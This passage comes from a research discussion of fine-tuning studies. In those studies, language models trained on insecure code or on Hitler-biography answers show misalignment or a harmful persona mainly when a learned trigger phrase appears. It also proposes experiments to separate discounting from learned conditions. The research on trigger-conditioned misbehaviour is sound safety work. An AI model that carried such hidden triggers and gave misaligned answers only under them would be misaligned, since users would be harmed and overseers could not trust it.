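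Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found more direct signs that misbehaviour can depend on a condition learned in training. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when a question came with a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code almost never misbehaved, with or without the note. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. In a separate experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced a similar effect.

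*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that had learned to associate risky advice with an invented word for quarantine. Negating the instruction that contained the word often still produced bad behaviour. A model that has learned to react to certain words might respond this way, whereas a person who had attributed her conduct to an order would have no reason to repeat it when the order was reversed.

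### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could distinguish discounting from rival explanations by training copies of one model on the same insecure code with three kinds of instruction. The first would give an outside cause, such as a teacher's request for flawed examples. The second would give an inside cause, such as enjoying other people's trouble. The third would be a name the model had already learned to associate with flawed code. Tan and colleagues did something similar when they taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and then used "You are Bob" as the instruction.

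All three instructions would have to make the code equally likely before training, and each would need thousands of wordings so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed phrase. The researchers would then remove the instructions, ask each copy of the model to describe itself, and measure how it behaved on other tasks. If the model discounts, the instruction that gives an outside cause should protect it, and the one that gives an inside cause should not. If the model only has less to learn, or only learns when to misbehave, all three should protect it about equally.

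Even a difference between the first two copies would not show whether the self-description affected the behaviour. To test this, the researchers could train the protected copy on statements that it had written the code because it wanted to, and train another copy on the same statements about a different model. If misbehaviour spread only in the copy trained on statements about itself, the self-description would have caused the spread.

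Nobody seems to have run this comparison. In the nearest experiment, Dubiński and colleagues measured both how models identified themselves and how they behaved. They trained GPT-4.1 on ninety harmless-looking personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with ordinary examples. When trained without an inoculating instruction, the model later gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked a question in the same unusual format as those ninety. When the training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time.

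When the researchers restored the instruction, the nine models that inoculation had worked on called themselves Hitler almost every time. Many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, though this varied greatly between models. Their self-description therefore depended on the wording of the prompt, which favours a learned condition over discounting. The instruction changed their self-description almost completely but their behaviour far less. They gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without the instruction and 13% with it.
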